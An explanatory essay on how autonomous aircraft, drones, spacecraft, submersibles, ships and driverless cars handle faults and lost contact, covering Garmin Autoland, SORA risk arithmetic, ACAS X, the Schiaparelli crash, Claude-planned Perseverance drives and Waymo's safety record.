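Garmin's Autoland, a rarely used fallback, can take over a light aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. It picks an airport, announces its plan by radio, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop. On 20 December 2025, it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, Garmin confirmed in a statement quoted in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025). The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", according to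 *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025).

FLYING Magazine reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. Nobody aboard was incapacitated, and the two pilots could have switched it off, but they left it on because flying conditions were complex.

The activation was reasonable even though the crew could have flown the aircraft. At that height, a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes, so a system that waited for proof of incapacity might start its descent too late. Acting early did little harm because the pilots could override the system. No one can override a drone that has lost its link, so a needless activation continues to the end unless the link returns.

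Autoland had been in this aircraft since February 2025, according to King Air Magazine, and had won a major aviation award for 2020. The fallback worked in its first emergency, years after it was introduced. But one success in one attempt is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of the same record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Autoland succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. At the present rate of emergencies that could take decades, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

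### Who is underneath: one flight under SORA

If every stage fails, the danger depends on who is below the aircraft. European authorities assess this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by an international group of aviation regulators. It covers flights too risky for the simplest rules but not risky enough to need the certification airliners do. The table applies the 2024 version, SORA 2.5, to an imaginary delivery flight over villages and farmland.

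| Step | In this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and people below | 2-metre wingspan, 30 m/s, 400 people per square kilometre | Ground risk class 5 |
| Shelter | Most people are indoors, under roofs the drone can't break | Class 4 |
| Softer impact | A parachute cuts the harm about tenfold | Class 3 |
| Other aircraft | Low flight in uncontrolled rural airspace | Air risk class b, second lowest of four |
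| Required assurance | Combine the ground and air classes | Level II of VI |

Without the roofs and the parachute, the flight would need level IV. The level determines how much evidence the operator must produce about the drone's design, its maintenance, the crew's training and the emergency procedures. At level II, the authority accepts many of the operator's own declarations, while at level IV the European Union Aviation Safety Agency checks the drone's design.

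With two mitigations, a drone can lose control far more often and still meet SORA's target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a crashing drone sweeps a strip 2.6 metres wide and 25 metres long, or 65 square metres, and kills everyone in it. With 400 people per square kilometre, each crash would kill 0.026 people on average. To meet the target, the drone could lose control no more than once in 26,000 hours. If the roofs and the parachute each cut deaths tenfold, the limit would be once in 260 hours.

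The argument now depends on the mitigations. The parachute has to work in at least nine out of ten real losses of control, including those where the drone has lost electrical power. The estimate of how many people are under shelter also has to hold at the time of the flight, and it may not on a sunny Saturday, when many villagers are in their gardens.

**Containment.** The calculation assumes that the drone comes down where the operator counted the people. SORA therefore requires a margin around the planned route, where emergency procedures can bring the drone back, and a further buffer on the ground in case it falls. The denser the population beyond the buffer, the stronger the evidence must be that the drone can't get there.

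The width of the buffer depends on how the flight ends. A drone that cuts its motors at 30 m/s and a height of 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands up to 135 metres ahead. Under a parachute that descends at 5 m/s, the same drone takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 10 m/s carries it 200 metres, so the gentler landing needs more empty ground. The common rule of thumb, a buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, would be too narrow in both cases.

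### Avoiding other aircraft without a pilot's eyes

A pilot in a cockpit is expected to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, but a drone beyond its operator's sight needs a *detect-and-avoid* system to do this. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), compares the available sensors. Most of the permissions it analysed rely on ADS-B, a radio signal that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. Drones can receive it from a few miles away.

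Many aircraft that fly low don't broadcast their position. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power the equipment, and some crop dusters and helicopters don't have to carry it. Cameras can detect these aircraft but confuse them with birds. Microphones pick up wind and traffic noise, and ground radar works at night but covers only one area. Pilots' groups want drones to carry ADS-B plus a second sensor. The extra weight could make a collision worse, as one drone company told GAO, but a sensor that prevents collisions may still be worth carrying.

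Range matters because the two aircraft approach each other quickly. If a helicopter at 60 m/s and a drone at 30 m/s are flying head-on, a signal received at 5 kilometres leaves 56 seconds before they meet, while a camera that detects the helicopter at 1.5 kilometres leaves 17 seconds.

**How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre.** After detection, a collision-avoidance system determines whether the aircraft should climb, descend, turn or carry on. The systems in today's airliners follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Their successor, the ACAS X family, has versions for airliners, helicopters, large unmanned aircraft and small drones. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used computers to derive its logic for the FAA.

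They described an encounter by a few numbers, such as the difference in height, the rates of climb and the time until the aircraft are closest. They then estimated how those numbers might change each second, and gave a cost to every bad outcome: a very high one for a near-collision, and lower ones for disturbing the pilot or reversing an instruction. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the computer works out

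*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the situation becomes *s′* a second later, and the last term is the cost of the best action from there. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. It stores the results in a large table, and in flight the aircraft looks up the action with the lowest cost.

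Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to an alert. Climbing now leaves a collision probability of 0.0003, so the expected penalty is 1 + 3 = 4. Waiting a second leaves a probability of 0.0005 and a 40 per cent chance of needing an alert later, so the expected penalty is 5 + 0.4 = 5.4, and the system climbs. If the collision probability were instead 0.00028 after climbing and 0.0003 after waiting, with the same chance of a later alert, the expected penalties would be 3.8 for climbing and 3.4 for waiting, and the system would wait.

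The table is optimal only for the probabilities and penalties that people put into it. Researchers therefore tested the logic in millions of simulated encounters modelled on radar recordings, adjusted the penalties when it alerted too often or too late, and tested it in flight. Others checked it by mathematical proof. Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out the conditions under which an instruction is certain to prevent a collision, given stated assumptions about how both aircraft fly, and found cases in which the version they examined gave an instruction that did not meet those conditions. Katz and colleagues (2017) checked neural networks that compressed an early version of the table for unmanned aircraft from more than 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. They proved that the networks had most of the properties tested and found an input that violated one.

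Like the ground-collision system in fighter jets, ACAS X reduces the hard decision to a problem small enough to check. But its lookup table cannot help with a glider that the sensors never detect. FAA officials told GAO that adapting ACAS to drones flying beyond their operator's sight was still at an early stage.

### The American rule that is still pending

The FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, and that on 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July. Until the rule is final, operators need individual permission. The FAA had granted more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025.

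Under the proposal summarised in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) could fly at or below 400 feet in areas the FAA had approved. Operators would need adequate radio coverage and a procedure for lost communications. Restrictions would tighten as population density increased, across five categories. Drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position.

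Under the proposed Part 108 rule, aircraft that don't broadcast their position would often have to give way to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, lists exceptions for aircraft using airports, flying in busy controlled airspace or flying over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association instead wants drones to avoid every aircraft, whether it broadcasts or not.

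The pilots have the better argument on this point. A pilot who spots a one-metre drone 400 metres away, with the two closing at 90 m/s, has 4.4 seconds before they meet. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. A duty to give way does little for either side if the person who has it can't carry it out. A cheap portable beacon for gliders, which the FAA hopes to enable, would help more, provided pilots carry it.

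### How many drones can one person supervise?

Under current rules, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. Wing's 2025 waiver allowed one pilot to control up to 50, but only over ground closed to the public, so it doesn't set a limit for ordinary deliveries. Under Part 108, the FAA would set the limit case by case.

If each drone needs two minutes of attention once in ten flight hours, fifty drones would keep a supervisor busy for 10 minutes in every hour. If a storm affects them all at once, the work adds up to 100 minutes. With 30 minutes of battery per drone, the supervisor would reach only 15 of the 50 in time, whereas stopped cars could wait their turn, though they would hold up traffic. The number of drones one person can safely supervise therefore depends mainly on how many can finish their flights without help. Wing's waiver reflects this by requiring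 that a failure in one drone not interfere with any other.

Under the proposed rules, a *flight coordinator* would watch the drones and intervene if necessary, using high-level commands, such as an order to land, instead of steering by hand. DLA Piper (2025) reports that many operators object that this rules out manual control. Manual control is useless once the link is lost, but it can help if the automation fails while the link still works.

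### Crashes at Amazon, and the effect of scale

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell at a test site in Oregon after their lidars gave false height readings in light rain. The software treated the drones as already on the ground and cut the motors in mid-air. Any code that can switch off the motors, including a flight termination system, needs strong protection against a false trigger.

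On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s struck the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. Nobody on the ground was seriously hurt. Before the FAA approved Amazon's BVLOS flights in 2024, the company had demonstrated that its drone steered away from other aircraft, but a crane is thin, doesn't broadcast its position and may not have been there the day before. The second crash is more troubling because the first drone's failure did not keep the next one off the route. A fleet needs a rule that closes a route as soon as a drone on it stops reporting.

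Part 108 would help regulators work out crash rates, since operators would have to report their flight hours as well as lost links, unplanned landings and flights into unauthorised areas.

Accident rates matter more as fleets grow. Zipline, another delivery company, is seeking approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson (Walsh, 2026, *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*). If each flight lasted ten minutes, the fleet would fly about 21,700 hours a day. If its drones lost control once every 260 flight hours, the rate that was good enough in the SORA example, about 83 would crash each day. Even at SORA's target of one death per million flight hours, the service would kill about eight people a year.

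## Out of contact for hours or days: spacecraft, ships and submersibles

A delivery drone that loses its link is back on the ground within the hour, because its battery allows nothing else. A spacecraft may have to manage alone for days, and its engineers often learn of a fault only after the craft has dealt with it or failed to. They therefore give it *fault protection*, software that works through up to four steps:

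1. **Detect.** The software compares temperatures, voltages and pointing with set limits. It usually acts only after several bad readings in a row, since radiation can corrupt a single one.
2. **Isolate.** It works out which unit is at fault, for instance by checking two gyroscopes against a camera that tracks the stars.
3. **Recover.** It restarts the faulty unit or switches to a spare, and the craft carries on.
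4. **Enter safe mode.** If recovery fails or the cause is unclear, the craft abandons its planned activities. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its heaters running, points an antenna at Earth, switches off everything else and waits for instructions.

A spacecraft needs no fuel to coast, so in safe mode it can often wait for weeks. Safe mode is a safe state, meaning one whose remaining risk is acceptable, only while the craft can maintain its power, temperature and orientation and has nothing it must do at a set time.

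Spacecraft also need a way to recover when commands stop arriving. Many have a *command-loss timer*, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If none comes for several days, the software treats the receiver as broken and switches to the spare. In April 1978, controllers went a week without sending a command to NASA's Voyager 2 probe, and it switched to its spare receiver, which had a hidden fault. The probe then switched back to its main receiver, which soon failed for good. Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty spare ever since, and engineers adjust the frequency of their signals so that it can receive them.

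### New Horizons: a safe mode that worked

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, engineers lost its signal at 1.54 pm Eastern time. According to Sky & Telescope (2015), the on-board software had detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup, put the craft into safe mode and commanded the backup to contact Earth. The signal returned at 3.15 pm. A message and its reply took 8.8 hours, so the craft had gone silent more than four hours before the engineers noticed, and by then it was already transmitting again.

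Receiving a large set of commands while compressing earlier science data had overloaded the main computer, according to I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*. NASA found no hardware or software fault on the craft. The cause was a timing flaw in the command sequence, so the fault protection had guarded the craft against a mistake made on Earth.

The recovery took three days, and the mission lost 30 observations. That loss was acceptable on 4 July but would not have been on 14 July. New Horizons was approaching at about 14 kilometres a second, so it would have travelled some 440,000 kilometres in the time needed for one exchange with Earth, and it could not turn back for the pictures it had missed.

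### When safe mode would lose the mission

Engineers suppress safe mode during one-time events. For the days around the Pluto flyby, they put New Horizons into an "encounter mode", in which the software would fix what it could after a fault and return to the planned sequence.

Entering orbit leaves even less room for error. Suppose a probe arriving at Mars has to fire its engine for 30 minutes so that the planet's gravity can capture it. Ten minutes into the burn, its computer restarts. If the probe then enters safe mode, the engine stays off and the probe flies past Mars. Signals take 20 minutes each way, so the engineers learn of the restart just as the burn should be ending.

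For that half hour, the probe has to be fail-operational. Before the burn, engineers disable many of the checks that lead to safe mode, loosen the limits on others and keep a second computer ready to take over. After a restart, the software resumes the burn. It measures how much speed the probe has lost instead of relying on the clock, so it can burn longer to make up for the interruption. A high temperature that would normally shut down the engine may be worth ignoring, because stopping would lose the mission anyway.

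Sometimes a spacecraft cannot carry on after a fault. In December 2010, a blocked valve led to engine damage on Japan's Akatsuki probe during the burn meant to put it into orbit around Venus. The craft began to swing round, and its software stopped the engine less than three minutes into the burn. Akatsuki flew past the planet and entered orbit five years later, using its small thrusters.

### Schiaparelli: acting on an impossible altitude

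A lander cannot pause at any point between entering an atmosphere and reaching the ground. Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, an abbreviated version of the inquiry's findings, reconstructs the descent:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung harder than its designers had predicted. It turned faster than its motion sensor could measure, so the sensor raised a warning flag.
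2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The estimate of its orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which made the lander almost upside down.
3. The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the height, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres became a height of minus 3.9 kilometres.
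4. A consistency check found that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. After five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.
5. Since the calculated height was below the limit for dropping the parachute, the lander dropped it and fired its thrusters.
6. The rule for switching off the thrusters used an estimate of the lander's energy, based on height and speed. The huge negative height satisfied the rule at once. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of the 30 given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.
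7. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

Continuing after the failed check was reasonable, because a lander that stops trying to land will crash. The designers' mistake was to plan for a faulty radar but not for a wrong estimate of orientation, which could also explain the disagreement. The radar's echoes from the ground were evidence that the lander was not upside down.

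The inquiry recommended simple checks. Height can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. These checks need no machine learning or second sensor, but they would have to trigger a useful response, since an alarm alone does not slow a falling lander. The inquiry thought the software could have used the radar to work out the lander's tilt and might still have landed it. Amazon's drones in Oregon needed the same kind of protection.

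Testing had missed the problem for two reasons. The engineers believed that the sensor's flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured this when they accepted the unit. ESA had earlier reported that the flag lasted about a second. At the same assumed turning rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have produced an error of two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded. The simulations also left out the way a parachute pulses at supersonic speed, so even thousands of runs would have been poor evidence that the landing would work. When NASA later ran more detailed simulations, the turning rate exceeded the sensor's limit in many of them.

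### Remote Agent and its deadlock

Conventional fault protection follows rules that engineers wrote for faults they had foreseen. In May 1999, NASA tried a more flexible approach on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, by handing control to an AI program called Remote Agent. Engineers sent it goals instead of timed commands. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, its executive carried them out, and its diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer what had broken. The engineers simulated several faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a thruster valve stuck shut, and Remote Agent worked around them.

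On the second day, it failed to switch off the ion engine on time. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition called *deadlock*. Bad timing can cause it in any software whose parts run side by side:

1. Part A checks whether a message from part B has arrived, and finds none.
2. B sends the message before A has started waiting for it.
3. A starts waiting, having missed the message. B is waiting for A's reply, so neither ever moves.

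The gap between A's check and its wait may last a fraction of a second, so a program can pass months of tests without a message arriving during it. About two years before the flight, a model checker, which tries every possible order of events, had found five timing errors in part of the executive (Havelund et al., 2000). The error that occurred in space was of the same type, but it was in code that nobody had checked this way.

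The deadlock did no lasting harm. The probe's ordinary fault protection was still running, and controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. They ran it again on 21 May, and it met the experiment's remaining goals. As with a Simplex monitor, the simpler fault protection software made it reasonable to try the complex software in flight.

### What Perseverance does without Earth

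NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives its total as 45.22 kilometres. The rover drove more than 90 per cent of that distance using its on-board AutoNav software, whereas the rovers Spirit and Opportunity used an earlier version for about 5 per cent of theirs. Perseverance has driven as far as 412 metres in a day.

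AutoNav builds a height map from pairs of pictures and lays out possible paths across it. For each path, it estimates how far the rover would tilt and whether the rover's underside would clear the rocks. The rover starts along the best path and repeats the calculation as it drives. A second computer speeds up the image processing. If no path passes these checks, the rover stops and waits for instructions from Earth.

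Perseverance took five and a half years to cover a distance that took Opportunity almost 15. Self-driving explains much of the difference, but mission planners also scheduled long drives between sampling sites. Soft sand can be perfectly flat, so a height map won't always reveal it. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Software called AEGIS lets the rover choose some of its own scientific targets. It finds rocks in a picture, ranks them by features scientists specify, such as size or brightness, and aims an instrument at the best one. Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS, on the older Curiosity rover, hit the desired type of material 93 per cent of the time, against an expected 24 per cent for aiming without it. Automating this decision early was sensible because a poor choice wastes only one measurement.

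### A route planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The demonstration is described in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, and in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The work went as follows:

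1. Engineers gave Claude pictures taken from orbit, data on slopes, and knowledge they had gathered over years of driving.
2. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own draft.
3. It wrote the route as commands in the rover's programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
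5. The rover's human drivers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, they had a better view of the sand ripples from ground-level pictures that Claude had not received, so they split the route more finely there.
6. They sent the plan to Mars, where AutoNav's job was to steer round obstacles between the waypoints.

According to Anthropic, only the draft of the route was made without input from human route planners, although JPL describes the route itself that way. No language model ran on the rover. The table shows what happens on Earth and what happens on Mars.

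| Decision | Where | Who or what makes it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and waypoints | Earth, before the drive | Usually people, in these two drives Claude | Simulation and human review |
| Path between waypoints | Mars, during the drive | AutoNav | Calculated tilt and clearance |
| Some scientific targets | Mars, after the drive | AEGIS | Criteria set by scientists |
| Response to a fault | Mars, at once | Fault protection | Rules written and tested beforehand |

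People can reject a bad plan on Earth and lose only time, but once the rover is moving, they are too late. The rover took two and a half hours to drive the 246 metres, about 100 metres an hour. Signals were taking 20 minutes each way, so if engineers had spotted a mistake in a picture and immediately sent a command to stop, the rover would have driven another 66 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command.

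Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often Claude's drafts would contain a dangerous mistake or how often the checks would miss one. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route, which is plausible, but Anthropic sells the model. The simulator is better evidence here than Schiaparelli's was, because engineers could compare it with years of real drives.

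### Estimating the chance of loss under ice

A submersible that gets into trouble in open water can drop a weight, float to the surface and call for help by satellite. Under an ice shelf, a floating sheet of ice that may be hundreds of metres thick, dropping the weight would pin it against the ice. It has to travel home instead, so its power, propulsion and navigation must keep working for hours. A single fault, such as a failed power supply, can disable all three.

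Autosub2, a British research submersible, disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf in February 2005. An inquiry could not establish the exact cause, but its leading explanations were a loss of power and an unintended abort. In an abort, the vehicle would have carried out a fallback procedure designed for open water while it was under the ice.

Before sending the underwater vehicle Autosub3 under Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009, researchers wanted an estimate of the risk. Autosub3 had never been lost, so counting past losses would have put its chance of survival at 100 per cent. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) instead used its 63 past faults and incidents. They asked eight experts to judge how likely each one would be to lead to the vehicle's loss if it happened in a given environment,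 since a fault that is a nuisance in open water may cause its loss under an ice shelf.

The researchers then built a *survival curve*, which gives the probability that the vehicle is still working after each distance. They adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In the usual method, each death lowers the curve. Here, each fault lowers it by a fraction of a loss:

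*S*(*d*) = product of (1 − *p*/*n*) for every fault that occurred before distance *d*

In this formula, *p* is the experts' estimate of the probability that the fault would cause a loss, and *n* is the number of past missions that reached the point where the fault occurred.

In this example, an imaginary submersible travels 30 kilometres under an ice shelf and 30 kilometres back, which takes about 11 hours at 1.5 metres a second. It had four serious faults in 20 earlier missions of various lengths.

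| Fault | Distance | Missions that got that far | Probability of loss under ice | Survival factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking connector | 1 km | 20 | 0.6 | 0.970 |
| Echo sounder drops out | 5 km | 16 | 0.2 | 0.988 |
| Navigation drifts | 20 km | 10 | 0.3 | 0.970 |
| Battery cuts out early | 45 km | 5 | 0.2 | 0.960 |

Multiplying the four factors gives a survival probability of 89 per cent, so the chance of loss is about 11 per cent.

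Operators can also use the curve to find ways to lower the risk. If the vehicle first travels two kilometres in open water beside the ship, a leaking connector will probably show up while the crew can still recover the vehicle. Removing the risk of a connector leak later in the mission cuts the chance of loss to 8 per cent. Turning back after 20 kilometres instead of 30 would avoid the distance at which the battery fault occurred and cut the chance of loss to about 4 per cent. But a programme of six full-length missions, each with an 8 per cent risk, would have about a 40 per cent chance of losing the vehicle.

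The estimate is least reliable at long distances, because few missions have supplied data there. If the experts had given the battery fault a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the risk after the trial run would be 16 per cent, not 8. The method also covers only the kinds of problem the vehicle has already had, so it cannot include a crack in the ice that traps the vehicle on its first visit. An engineer who redesigns the battery has to decide how much weight to give the old fault.

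Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the glacier. That is encouraging, but a vehicle with an 8 per cent risk of being lost on each mission would also return from all six about 60 per cent of the time.

The loss of Ran, a submersible owned by the University of Gothenburg, shows that a good record can give little reassurance. Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres beneath the Dotson ice shelf in Antarctica in 2022, but failed to return from a dive there in January 2024. A vehicle with a 3.4 per cent risk of being lost on each 50-kilometre mission would still have about an even chance of completing 1,000 kilometres. Nobody has recovered Ran, so engineers can't examine it to find the fault, which their next estimate of risk should take into account.

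### The new code for autonomous ships

A ship that loses power stays afloat but drifts with the wind and current. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for cargo ships that sail autonomously or under remote control. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says the code applies from 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Fully crewless ships are still few, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). IMO's road map allows for a change of date if the mandatory code is not mature enough.

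The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of each system from the *operational envelope* of the whole ship:

- In a **degraded state**, one system has left its ODD but the ship is still within its envelope. A ship that has lost one of two radars might be able to continue.
- A **fallback state** is a predefined state that the ship enters when it can't stay within its envelope, for example because it has lost both radars in fog.
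- A **contingency plan** applies when the ship has gone beyond every fallback state.

Under the code, designers should be able to test how a ship enters a fallback state and recovers from it. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. The machinery should support these states even without a connection, and the ship should be able to anchor autonomously or by remote command. If attackers compromise the control centre, the ship should be able to cut the link and enter a fallback state, unless someone can take control from elsewhere.

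Unlike J3016, the code limits the remaining risk, since a fallback state should not result in an "intolerable risk". However, it defines this only as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the country where the ship is registered has to agree a more useful limit with the ship's developer.

A human master must also be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may be on shore if nobody is on board. If the link fails, a master on shore cannot intervene, so the ship has to follow its fallback plan until contact returns.

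The code lets designers choose fallback states for each ship and phase of a voyage, because no option, including drifting or anchoring, is safe in every situation.

| Fallback | Where it can work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position under power | Open water, with engine and steering working | A blackout stops both |
| Drift | Open ocean, far from land and traffic | Wind pushes the ship towards rocks or into a shipping lane |
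| Anchor | Shallow water with a firm seabed | The water is too deep, the anchor drags in a storm, or it cuts a cable |
| Continue slowly to shelter | A nearby refuge and reliable navigation | The ship can't detect other vessels |

Suppose a ship loses power six nautical miles (11 kilometres) from a coast, and the wind pushes it towards land at two knots. It will run aground in three hours. A tug 40 nautical miles away, travelling at 12 knots, will arrive 20 minutes too late. As a rule of thumb, an anchor chain should be five times as long as the water is deep, so a ship with 300 metres of chain can anchor in up to about 60 metres of water. If the seabed rises to that depth two nautical miles from shore, the ship can't anchor effectively for the first two hours. In the middle of the Atlantic, the same ship could drift less than 100 nautical miles in two days, probably without hitting anything.

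Even after a tug arrives, somebody has to attach a line, so IMO wants uncrewed ships to have emergency towing gear that works remotely or autonomously if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

Ships have the least time to respond to a failure in harbours. In March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power on its way out of Baltimore and hit a bridge about four minutes later, killing six road workers. The ship had a full crew and a pilot aboard, who dropped an anchor but could not stop it in time. IMO manoeuvring standards allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its length while stopping with its engine in full reverse, which is 3 kilometres for a ship 200 metres long. An autonomous ship passing a bridge would therefore need tugs already alongside or backup power that takes over within seconds.

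## How safe is safe enough, and what the driving record shows

Tugs and backup power make a drifting ship less likely to hit a bridge, but they can't rule it out. Every safeguard leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. For driverless cars, most proposals involve a comparison with human drivers, and one company, Waymo, has now driven far enough to make that comparison meaningful.

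### Four tests of acceptable risk

| Test | A fleet passes if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk is one that society would judge unacceptable in context | Somebody has to decide what is unreasonable |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | It needs a price for safety, and usually an upper limit on risk as well |
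| Positive risk balance | It does less harm in total than human drivers would | It can still be worse in some places or for some people |
| Competent and careful driver | It is at least as safe as a driver who is sober, alert and prudent | Nobody has crash statistics for such drivers |

Waymo's overall goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. It breaks down the possible hazards and sets *acceptance criteria*, limits the system must meet before release. One criterion might be a maximum rate of collisions with cyclists. Because "unreasonable" doesn't specify a number, the strictness of the test depends on who sets those limits.

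ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law. Suppose preventing a death is worth £2 million. A company would probably have to make a software change that costs £3 million and would prevent one death, because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the benefit. It wouldn't have to spend £500 million for the same benefit. A company therefore has to make cheap improvements even if its cars are already safer than human drivers.

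In 2017, the German government's ethics commission made a positive risk balance, meaning less harm than human driving causes, a condition for licensing automated cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Average human driving is less safe than that because it includes driving by people who are drunk, drowsy or texting. If such people drove 5 per cent of all miles but had 40 per cent of injury crashes, everyone else would crash at 63 per cent of the average rate. A fleet that crashed at 80 per cent of the average rate would have a positive risk balance but fail the British standard.

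### "It crashes less than people, so it should be allowed"

Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* puts the case for this argument by calling the human driver "the control group". There is also a cost to waiting. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled both options and found that releasing cars only slightly better than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument has three premises:

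1. The comparison with human drivers is fair.
2. Total harm is what matters.
3. The past crash rate will hold after the software and the territory change.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the objection that a drug company can't avoid the rules on trials by pointing out that cancer patients would die anyway. The analogy is strong for a fleet with no driving record, especially since other road users never agreed to take part. It is weaker for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, because its record can be compared with that of human drivers, and regulators approve drugs based on that kind of comparison.

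### How many miles without a death?

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles with no deaths, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their result as 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years.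 At its 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, it would need about 16 months.

The target changes as human driving does. According to NHTSA, the US rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which puts the target at 252 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which would raise the target to about 272 million miles.

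Passing this test would show only that a fleet is no worse than average. To measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the 2016 rate.

### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about the distance in RAND's calculation. But that calculation doesn't apply to Waymo's record, because it assumes no deaths and Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes.

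The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. Miller (2026) describes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* how a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit cars waiting at a red light, killing a person in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the rider and drove off, and the rider died, according to Boing Boing (2025). A third crash, in Dallas, came after the June cut-off. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car knocked a man into a Waymo car in the opposite lane.

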